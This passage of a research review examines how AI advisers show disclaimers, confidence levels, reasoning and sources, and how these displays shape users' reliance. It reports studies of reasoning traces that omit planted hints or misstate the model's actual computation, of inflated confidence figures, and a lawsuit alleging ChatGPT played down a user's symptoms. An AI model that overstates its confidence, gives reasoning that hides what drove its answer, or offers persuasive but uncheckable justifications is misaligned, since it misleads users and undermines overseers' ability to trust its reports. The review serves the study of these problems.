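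The decline in disclaimers may therefore be less harmful than it looks. Models have improved, and readers could never tell from a stock sentence such as "I am not a doctor" which answers were likely to be wrong. Sharma and colleagues' results give this reading some support. Among the models that interpreted images, those with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). In answers to written questions, disclaimers seem to have followed the topic more than the risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake could be dangerous.

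The case is weaker for images. Models gave more disclaimers on high-risk images than on low-risk ones, and GPT-4 Turbo gave them on 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. Those warnings carried some information about the patient, but they tracked how serious the finding was rather than how unsure the model was, and these can differ because an obvious tumour can be grave yet easy to identify.

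The correlation with accuracy doesn't show that companies dropped disclaimers because their models had become more trustworthy. Newer models tend to be more accurate, and they may include fewer disclaimers for unrelated reasons. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may prioritise fluent conversation and user engagement, but they acknowledge that outsiders can't see which design changes caused the decline. Preference training could also have caused it without anyone making a decision about medical warnings, because reward models heavily penalise expressions of doubt.

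How much disclaimers protect people is also uncertain. Reis cites one study in which they had little effect on how readers perceived AI-generated content, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. Dropping disclaimers distorts no decisions if they have no effect, but if they do send people to a doctor, losing them could matter most in the rare cases where an answer fails to recommend seeing one.

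According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, ChatGPT first told a user to see a physician. A lawsuit filed in July 2026 alleges that in later conversations it dropped this advice, played down his symptoms and suggested specific drugs, which delayed treatment for a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. OpenAI responded that its terms of service tell people not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. Sharma and colleagues' study and the later one both examined replies to single questions, so neither could have detected a warning that disappears later in a conversation.

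## Showing confidence to the user in numbers and words

Unlike a stock disclaimer, a confidence display can help users see which answers to doubt, if it varies with the chance that the answer is right. If a company showed an honest figure despite the incentives to overstate its system's confidence, people would ideally follow the advice more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. In experiments, honest figures have only part of this effect, and some researchers have found that a deliberately inaccurate figure can help people more than an honest one.

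### What each kind of display conveys

| Display | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Pneumonia (60%)" | Users can weigh it against the cost of an error | People read the same figure differently |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but it looks like pneumonia" | Easy to take in | Vague about the amount of doubt |
| Range | "Three to nine days in hospital" | Shows how far off an estimate could be | Suits only quantities, and means little without a probability |
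| Ranked list | "1. Pneumonia 2. Bronchitis 3. Asthma" | Shows the alternatives | Hides how far the first option is ahead |
| Nothing | "Pneumonia" | Quick to read | Sounds certain, however unsure the system is |

Percentages and charts are the most precise displays, but even experts often misread them, and people tend to find words more intuitive, according to research reviewed in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). A range can warn users that a prediction is uncertain, but Gaertig and Simmons found that it can also persuade them to accept the prediction, even a bad one. A ranked list without percentages looks the same whether the system gives its top three options 90%, 8% and 2% or 40%, 35% and 25%, although a doctor should probably order more tests in the second case.

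### Labels that fit the advice and labels that mislead

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% unaided.

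On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was appropriate because the AI was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy on these puzzles by 20 percentage points. On seven others, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only two points. The remaining five suggestions were labelled moderately confident.

The labels had their largest effect on how people treated good advice. When participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI suggested the right one, they switched more than half the time if the label was "highly confident". If it was "slightly confident", they usually kept their wrong answer. Understating confidence can therefore also do serious harm, by causing under-reliance.

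Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels calibrated, but these labels met a much higher standard because they were never wrong, while even a calibrated system gets some of its high-confidence answers wrong. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what labels that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones would bring. Every suggestion carried a label, so the experiment can't show whether fitting labels are better than none. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gain.

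Participants also rated each suggestion's usefulness from 1 to 4. Highly confident suggestions averaged 2.48 and slightly confident ones 1.87. The label's accuracy made much less difference, with averages of 2.21 for accurate labels and 2.09 for misleading ones. A company that designed its display to please users would therefore gain more by raising the stated confidence than by making it accurate.

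### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim and colleagues tested verbal hedges on 404 American crowdworkers, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft Copilot's real answers in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

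| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Unhedged AI answers made people less accurate than having no AI, largely because they looked things up less often. Participants without the AI reported basing 92.9% of their answers on their own internet searches, compared with 19.1% for those who saw unhedged answers. First-person hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant.

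First-person hedges helped most, but they also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.91 in the group with first-person hedges, 3.25 in the group without hedges and 3.36 in the group with impersonal ones. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, in addition to the bias against hedges in training.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more careful in general. When the search engine gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge.

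More caution helps only if the advice is wrong often enough. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the search engine was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. If these effects stayed the same for better systems, hedging at random would lower accuracy overall once more than about 74% of the answers were right. To help, a more accurate system would have to hedge mainly on the answers it was likely to get wrong. Even that might not help, because the matched hedges that Steyvers and colleagues tested didn't improve people's own answers.

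### How an AI's confidence rubs off on its users

People decide whether to take advice partly by comparing the adviser's confidence with their own. A confidence display can therefore affect how much they rely on the advice by changing how sure they feel about their own judgement.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, occupation and education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The confidence displayed by the AI averaged 80.4%, close to its 80% accuracy. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

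While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after they stopped working with it. Their accuracy didn't change. The shift was similar whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or decided by itself while they watched. It was weaker when participants were told after each prediction whether they had been right. With this feedback, their confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

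In the middle stage, most participants (201 of 270) were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so any further drift towards the AI's confidence would worsen their calibration. Suppose someone who is right 64% of the time says she is 70% sure. If the AI disagrees with 75% confidence, she follows it. Once her confidence has drifted up to 78%, she keeps her own answer, although the AI is still more likely to be right.

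The results fit this example. Among participants who received AI advice, those with worse calibration rejected more of the AI's correct predictions and ended up less accurate, though they also accepted fewer of its wrong ones. The correlations were modest and don't show that the drift caused the errors. Li and colleagues also had no group that completed all three stages without an AI, so practice may explain some of the change in confidence.

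### When an inaccurate figure helps

If people respond badly to honest confidence figures, a designer could change the figures to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities in photographs, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. Participants answered a two-option question, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. They knew the advice was about 80% accurate, but left their response essentially unchanged about half the time. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, so its confidence was roughly calibrated.

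The researchers used thousands of these responses to train a model of how people react to advice. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead the simulated people to the best final answers, and found that it was to inflate the confidence without changing the recommendations or their ranking by confidence.

Overstating an AI's confidence can improve a person's answers when she relies on the AI too little. Suppose she and the AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. If the AI shows an honest 70% and she switches to its answer half the time, regardless of who is right, she gets 50 right, 35 from switching and 15 from staying. If the AI falsely shows 90% and she switches 80% of the time, she gets 62 right, 56 from switching and six from staying.

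Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited about 50 new participants for each task and showed them either the honest or the inflated figures. The inflated figures improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The same adjustment raised British participants' accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the American and British results.

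The method depends on the AI being right more often than the person when they disagree. If the AI in the example were right on only 40 of the 100 questions, the same inflation would reduce her correct answers from 50 to 44. The experimental results are consistent with this, since gains were larger on paintings and cities, where the advice was about 90% accurate, than on sarcasm and incomes, where it was 78% accurate.

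Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that calibration alone can leave even a perfectly sensible user unable to make good decisions when she has her own view of the case. Suppose a doctor must decide which of 200 patients to treat, and treatment is worthwhile if the chance of benefit is above 50%. The table shows how many patients would benefit.

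| | Software shows 40% | Software shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor leans against treatment | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Doctor leans towards treatment | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The bottom row shows that the software is perfectly calibrated. When only the doctor or only the software is optimistic about a patient, that one has often picked up something the other missed. When both are optimistic, the same symptom has often misled them both. The best policy is to treat only the two groups with an 80% chance of benefit, which gives the right decision for 142 patients. But a sensible doctor who treats patients when only one of the two is optimistic will also treat them when both are, so she can make the right decision for at most 132.

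The remedy is to calibrate the software separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. She would give her view first, and the software would then show 30%, 80%, 80% or 40%, depending on the group. If she treated every patient whose figure was above 50%, she would get all 142 decisions right. These figures are still honest, so the argument supports stricter calibration rather than deliberate inflation.

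The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the theory. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* uses existing data on the same four kinds of task that Vodrahalli and colleagues studied. It reports that people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the cities task, where contradictions like the one in the table were rarest. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution.

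*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI and could change their guess. The researchers varied which cards people saw, so that participants' own impressions matched the AI's figures well in some groups and badly in another. When participants had first guessed the less likely colour, those in the well-matched groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly matched group.

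Those groups had also seen different cards, so the comparison is hard to interpret. In a cleaner test, another group saw the same kind of cards as the group with the worst fit, but the researchers adjusted the AI's figures to suit the participants' own confidence. The adjustment improved their choices by only about two points.

An inaccurate display of confidence may also improve people's judgement after they stop using the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first practised with the right answers, then with predictions from an image classifier that was about 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities,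 most of which were either 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. A third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the true frequencies fell by 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between them.

The improvement probably came from the same drift that Li and colleagues observed, but here it helped. A novice who is right 70% of the time but says she is 90% sure has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If watching a cautious classifier brings her confidence down to 80%, her score improves to 0.22. A well-calibrated classifier with 94% accuracy will usually be more than 90% sure, so watching it gives her no reason to change. Participants seem to have become more cautious overall without learning which cells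 deserved more doubt. The experiment tested them within a single session, so the improvement may not last.

This finding conflicts with the case for inflating confidence. A display that overstates the software's confidence may help a doctor make today's decision, but understating it may improve her judgement when she works without the software. A hospital that uses the same display to treat patients and train junior doctors would have to choose between these aims or show different figures for each.

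### What deliberate miscalibration requires

Inflating an AI's stated confidence helps people who ignore too much good advice, but makes things worse for those who already accept too much bad advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested amateurs, not experts, on tasks where the AI usually did better than the participants. They say that a practical version of this adjustment would need an accurate model of the people using it.

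Even the same person may need different adjustments at different times. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose simulated patients with help from a simulated AI whose confidence was calibrated. After each case, the doctors learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Inflating the displayed confidence would make doctors less likely to reject right diagnoses but more likely to accept wrong ones. The researchers also tried to infer trust from users' behavior alone but couldn't reliably identify when it was high or low, so a company would struggle to know which adjustment a doctor needed.

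Users may also adapt to inflated figures. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on whether individual answers were right and assumed that their reactions would stay the same. If the person in the earlier example learned that a displayed 90% meant 70%, she might go back to switching half the time. The company could raise the figure again, but the scale stops at 100%, so repeated inflation would squeeze all the figures together at the top and make strong recommendations hard to tell from weak ones. It could also make an honest competitor's 70% look poor. If the company disclosed its formula, users could work out the honest figure, because the adjustment preserves the order of the confidence levels, but disclosure might also undo the benefit.

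The research could also give vendors a respectable excuse for inflating confidence. A buyer who discovered that a vendor was showing 90% when the calibrated figure was 70% couldn't tell from the figures alone whether the vendor was trying to correct users' under-reliance or wanted more business. A vendor that meant to help could publish the calibrated figures and run a trial of whether its own customers made better decisions with the inflated ones.

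The researchers don't recommend secretly inflating the confidence shown to users. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and say their methods aren't ready for practical use. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that the calibrated probability should remain available and that any adjustment for teaching should be explicit. Those conditions would rule out most of the abuse, but nobody has shown that the benefits persist once users know about the adjustment.

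Even the confidence figure that a vendor would disclose as honest can depend on how the vendor asks the language model for it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took 99 trivia questions that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had already answered and asked each model how likely its answers were to be right. They then asked again with two equivalent prompts, one of which asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. The answers stayed fixed, but the stated confidence moved by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the prompt. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, it crossed the 80% mark.

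A firm that acts only on recommendations above 80% would have reversed its decision on those answers because of the wording alone. Some of Sonnet's changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers couldn't control its randomness, but DeepSeek changed too, even with its randomness set to the minimum. A vendor could try several reasonable prompts, keep the one that produced the highest confidence, and truthfully tell customers that it was showing the model's own estimate.

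## Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation

A confidence figure suggests how far to trust a recommendation, but not where it might be wrong. Reasons could show that. If software recommends a drug because the patient's kidneys are healthy, a doctor can look at the latest blood test and reject the advice if it shows otherwise. But reasons can also make advice more convincing without giving anyone a way to check it, and a company that earns money when people follow its advice gains from any reason that convinces them.

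### What the displayed reasoning is

An interface can present three kinds of text as the reasoning behind an answer. A reasoning trace is what the model writes while working towards the answer. A summary condenses the trace. An after-the-fact explanation is an argument for the answer that a model writes afterwards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead of raw traces, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

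The reasoning a model shows may not match the process that produced its answer. A written reasoning trace influences the answer, because the model builds on the words it has already written, but the network also does computation that never appears in the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a trace can be a valid proof without being the computation the model performed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to work out the perimeter without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

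A model's stated reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 open reasoning models acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found omissions without planted hints. In one case, a model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and the reasoning didn't show it.

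A summary of a reasoning trace can lose more of the reasoning than the trace itself, and an explanation written afterwards may come from a model that didn't help find the answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 answered the questions, GPT-4o-mini summarised its traces and DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations.

The wording of a trace is also a poor guide to the model's internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model score how decisive traces sounded, from 0 to 1. Traces from a small version of DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.83 on olympiad mathematics, where the model got 63% right, and still averaged 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% right. Across seven models, the wording didn't reliably match any of three estimates of internal confidence, though the estimates also disagreed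 with one another.

A reasoning trace can be useful even if it misdescribes how the model worked. If the written steps prove a theorem, the theorem is true however the model found it. The mismatch matters more when users can't verify the conclusion. Suppose a bank's software rejects an applicant because of her postcode but lists her low income as the reason. A loan officer who confirms her income won't learn that her postcode led to the rejection.

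### When people know something the AI doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. After studying ten past decisions, participants judged 40 candidates and earned 7.5 cents for each right decision. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI saw the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the right answer. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

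Participants made each decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines that all reached the same conclusion. When participants had the extra rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the long one. The reasoning made them more willing to follow an AI that they knew was missing the most important fact, and the brief version had nearly the same effect as the long one.

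Once participants had the personality rating, accuracy improved by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning, 16.2 in the group that saw the brief version and 15.0 in the group that saw the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning crowds out people's own knowledge. But part of the difference may arise because the groups that saw reasoning started out more accurate. The researchers also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, where people did well to follow the AI, so those groups could gain less afterwards without ending up less accurate.

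The design still makes some loss of accuracy likely. Chen and colleagues set up the task so that people with all three ratings would be more accurate than the AI. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the more accurate judge must be right in most of their disagreements. Participants who deferred to the AI more often would therefore lose accuracy unless they were good at choosing when to defer, and they got no feedback to help them learn.

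### Right and wrong answers under five displays

Higher agreement is harmless if people agree more only when the AI is right. Palod and colleagues tested this by asking 125 high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics questions from India's engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers split the participants evenly between five displays.

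| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not applicable |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

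The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this conclusion more strongly for explanations than for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones, so the trace seems to have helped them a little.

Arguments for and against were the only display that raised acceptance of right answers and noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong ones, by seven points. That drop could easily be chance, as could the four-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers with one-sided explanations, because each percentage for wrong answers rests on only about 100 judgements.

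People were more likely to have accepted an answer when they rated its trace helpful, but less likely to have judged the answer correctly. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

### The errors readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 people saw one social situation, an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest skipped a necessary step, contradicted itself, or included an invented detail.

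When the researchers asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0% of people spotted the contradictions and 66.3% the invented details, but only 39.4% spotted the omissions. Some of these correct answers will have been lucky guesses, since 15.5% also reported an error when the reasoning was sound. Omissions are hard to spot because there is nothing on the page to notice. They were also the most common error in the reasoning the researchers collected from six AI models.

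Park and colleagues also changed the tone, using words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". People reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the tone was confident, 47.0% when neutral and 50.4% when hedged. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest for omissions. Tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a survey of trust wouldn't have shown that confident wording made them less likely to notice errors.

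Tidier reasoning doesn't reliably help people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The favourite, with 26% of the votes, set out a plan and then carried it out. People using it located 57.1% of the planted errors and reported errors in 19.2% of the sound reasoning. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which got 22% of the votes, they located 95.5% of the planted errors and reported errors in 7.7% of the sound reasoning. These rates come from few cases per format. Plain steps also got the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding, so people's opinions weren't all wrong.

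Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed a format to make reasoning easier to check. Each step included everything needed to verify it, and users could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. In a test with 80 people, those who used the format rated it more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. They correctly judged 62% of the answers, compared with 68% for people who saw ordinary reasoning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The new format was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

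### Source passages

A source passage gives users text that the model didn't write. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had taken from science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that a standard search method ranked as most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

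| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The share of wrong answers caught can be calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people who saw explanations made up for the errors they missed by almost never rejecting a right answer. People who saw passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, while those who had the whole article rejected about 9%, so the passages caused some under-reliance.

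The test put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given, though it sometimes objected anyway. The result therefore applies to one-sided justifications, and an AI that checked for errors might do better. When answers drew on several parts of an article, people with the whole text were the most accurate, though their lead over the passage group wasn't statistically significant.

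Explanations may do less harm when they appear next to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents they could open with a click on the same screen. Participants chose to use the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Explaining the verdict or the AI's uncertainty did not significantly change these choices, participants' confidence or their trust. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

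The explanations reduced how much people checked. With an explanation, 55% to 57% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 83% without one. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The results do suggest that where evidence is placed affects whether people open it, since only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite.

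A November 2026 experiment on parole decisions also found that explanations didn't make people more compliant. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them. Their confidence hardly changed, and neither difference was significant. The study was small, but its figures make a four-point rise in agreement, like the one in the hiring experiment, unlikely for this task. These explanations addressed the fairness of the AI's advice, and they may prompt more caution than reasoning that leads to a recommendation.

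Making evidence visible doesn't guarantee that people act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. The researchers note that several participants were short of time and did little editing.

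### Reasons that can be checked and reasons that only persuade

On this evidence, the most useful thing to show is a relevant source passage beside the claim it supports. Short, plain reasoning steps can help when readers can rework them. Showing arguments against an answer is promising, but there is little evidence for it. Confident wording and one-sided justifications mainly persuade users, and elaborate formats can please them without improving their judgement.

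Naming an authority without linking to it also gives users little to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 answers from real chatbot conversations and detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of them, but web addresses in only 1.33%. The detector was correct about two-thirds of the time in a small check, and the saved conversations may have lost some links, so the true gap is probably smaller. Biswas and Lin warn that a transparency score that treated such appeals and links alike would reward answers for sounding well sourced. A legal duty to show the basis of a recommendation would have the same weakness if any plausible explanation satisfied it.

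A vendor choosing among Irons and colleagues' three displays would pick the AI explanations whether it went by trust, speed or average usefulness rating, even though people who used them missed more than half of the errors. Trust ratings can't measure this because users don't know which errors they have missed. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7, while those who failed to notice one rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 given by people who saw sound reasoning.

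Better checking can therefore lower a product's scores. If those ratings held steady, a display that raised the share of people who noticed an error from 40% to 70% would cut average trust in flawed answers from about 2.7 to 2.3. A vendor that watched only the average would conclude that the product had got worse. To tell better checking from a worse product, the vendor would have to include answers it knew to be wrong and record how often users accepted them, separately from how often they accepted right ones. That takes more work than a satisfaction survey, because somebody has to establish the right answers first.

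## Appearing novel and being novel

Advice can also appeal to people because it seems original. Someone who asks an AI system for a research topic or a business plan usually wants something they haven't thought of. They can tell at once whether they have heard a suggestion before, but finding out whether anybody else has can take days.

### Three senses of "new"

An idea can be new to the reader, who hasn't met it before, or new to the field, where nobody has published or tried it. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) count new combinations of known parts and uses of a known method in a new setting as novel, so an idea can be new to the field even if all its parts are known. A fashionable idea, one that many people have recently started to recommend, may sound fresh even though it is already widely known.

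A restaurant owner who asks a chatbot how to fill her tables on Tuesdays only needs an idea that is new to her. A quiz night may qualify, even though pubs have run them for decades. But a scientist choosing next year's project needs an idea that is new to the field. If the chatbot suggests one without naming the paper it repeats, and she spends months on a project she would have dropped had she been told, the advice has distorted her decision.

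Users who rate an answer on the spot don't yet know whether it is new to the field, so when they reward novelty, they can only reward the answer for being new to them or for sounding up to date. This is an inference from what users can observe, and nobody seems to have measured how much they reward apparent or actual novelty.

### Why contests reward unusual advice

Economists have studied a related incentive among human forecasters. Suppose an event is 60% likely, nine advisers have predicted it, and everyone who turns out to be right shares one prize. If a tenth adviser also predicts it, she has a 60% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, or 0.06 of it on average. If she predicts that the event won't happen, she has a 40% chance of winning the whole prize, or 0.40 of it on average. She can therefore expect to win almost seven times as much by dissenting, even though she thinks the dissenting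 forecast is probably wrong.

If the other nine can change their forecasts too, the group will settle with six predicting the event and four predicting against it. Each then expects a tenth of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. A client who picks one of the ten at random will hear a correct forecast 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if all ten gave their honest view.

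Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, a working paper that they published in 2006, analyse contests in which each forecaster also has some private evidence. An honest forecast is a weighted average of what the public information suggests and what the private evidence suggests. If the public information has precision ν and the private evidence has precision τ (precision is one divided by the variance), the private evidence should get a weight of τ/(τ + ν). In a winner-take-all contest with many forecasters, it gets a larger weight:

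(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

If public information points to economic growth of 2% and a forecaster's own, equally precise evidence points to 4%, she would honestly give each a weight of 50% and forecast 3.0%. In a contest, she would give her own evidence a weight of 62% and enter 3.2%. She moves further from the public estimate because fewer rivals will share the prize if she is right.

The exaggeration does more harm when forecasters know little. If a forecaster's own evidence is a tenth as precise as the public information, she should give it a weight of 9%, but the contest leads her to give it 27%. Her average squared error is then about 26% larger than if she had repeated the public forecast.

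Ottaviani and Sørensen note that readers who understand the contest can in principle infer the honest forecast. They also cite data on professional forecasters that fit the contest theory. However, a wish to seem well informed can pull forecasts towards the consensus instead. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models both motives together.

Applying the contest theory to AI advisers is also an inference. A user who puts the same question to three chatbots and acts on the most interesting answer is running a small contest. In a forecasting contest, a dissenter still has to be right to win, but this user picks a winner before anyone knows which answer is right. That could strengthen the incentive to give unusual advice. But many users may prefer familiar advice that sounds safe, which would create the opposite incentive.

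There is little direct evidence about novelty incentives in decision-support products already in use. Nobody appears to have shown that customers pay more for advice that sounds original, or that a company has trained a commercial adviser to give such advice. The incentive is easier to see in experimental software that generates research ideas. Many developers use novelty scores to compare these systems and to decide which ideas a system keeps, according to *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026).

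### The same ideas before and after someone tried them

The best-known test of these systems is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers paid 49 experts on language technology to write one project proposal each, and an AI system running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model edited all the proposals into the same style, and 79 experts then reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84.

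Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their novelty scores (0.73) and hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.10). An adviser judged by such reviewers would gain more from seeming original than from proposing something practical. Even so, the AI proposals scored higher on novelty but not significantly higher overall.

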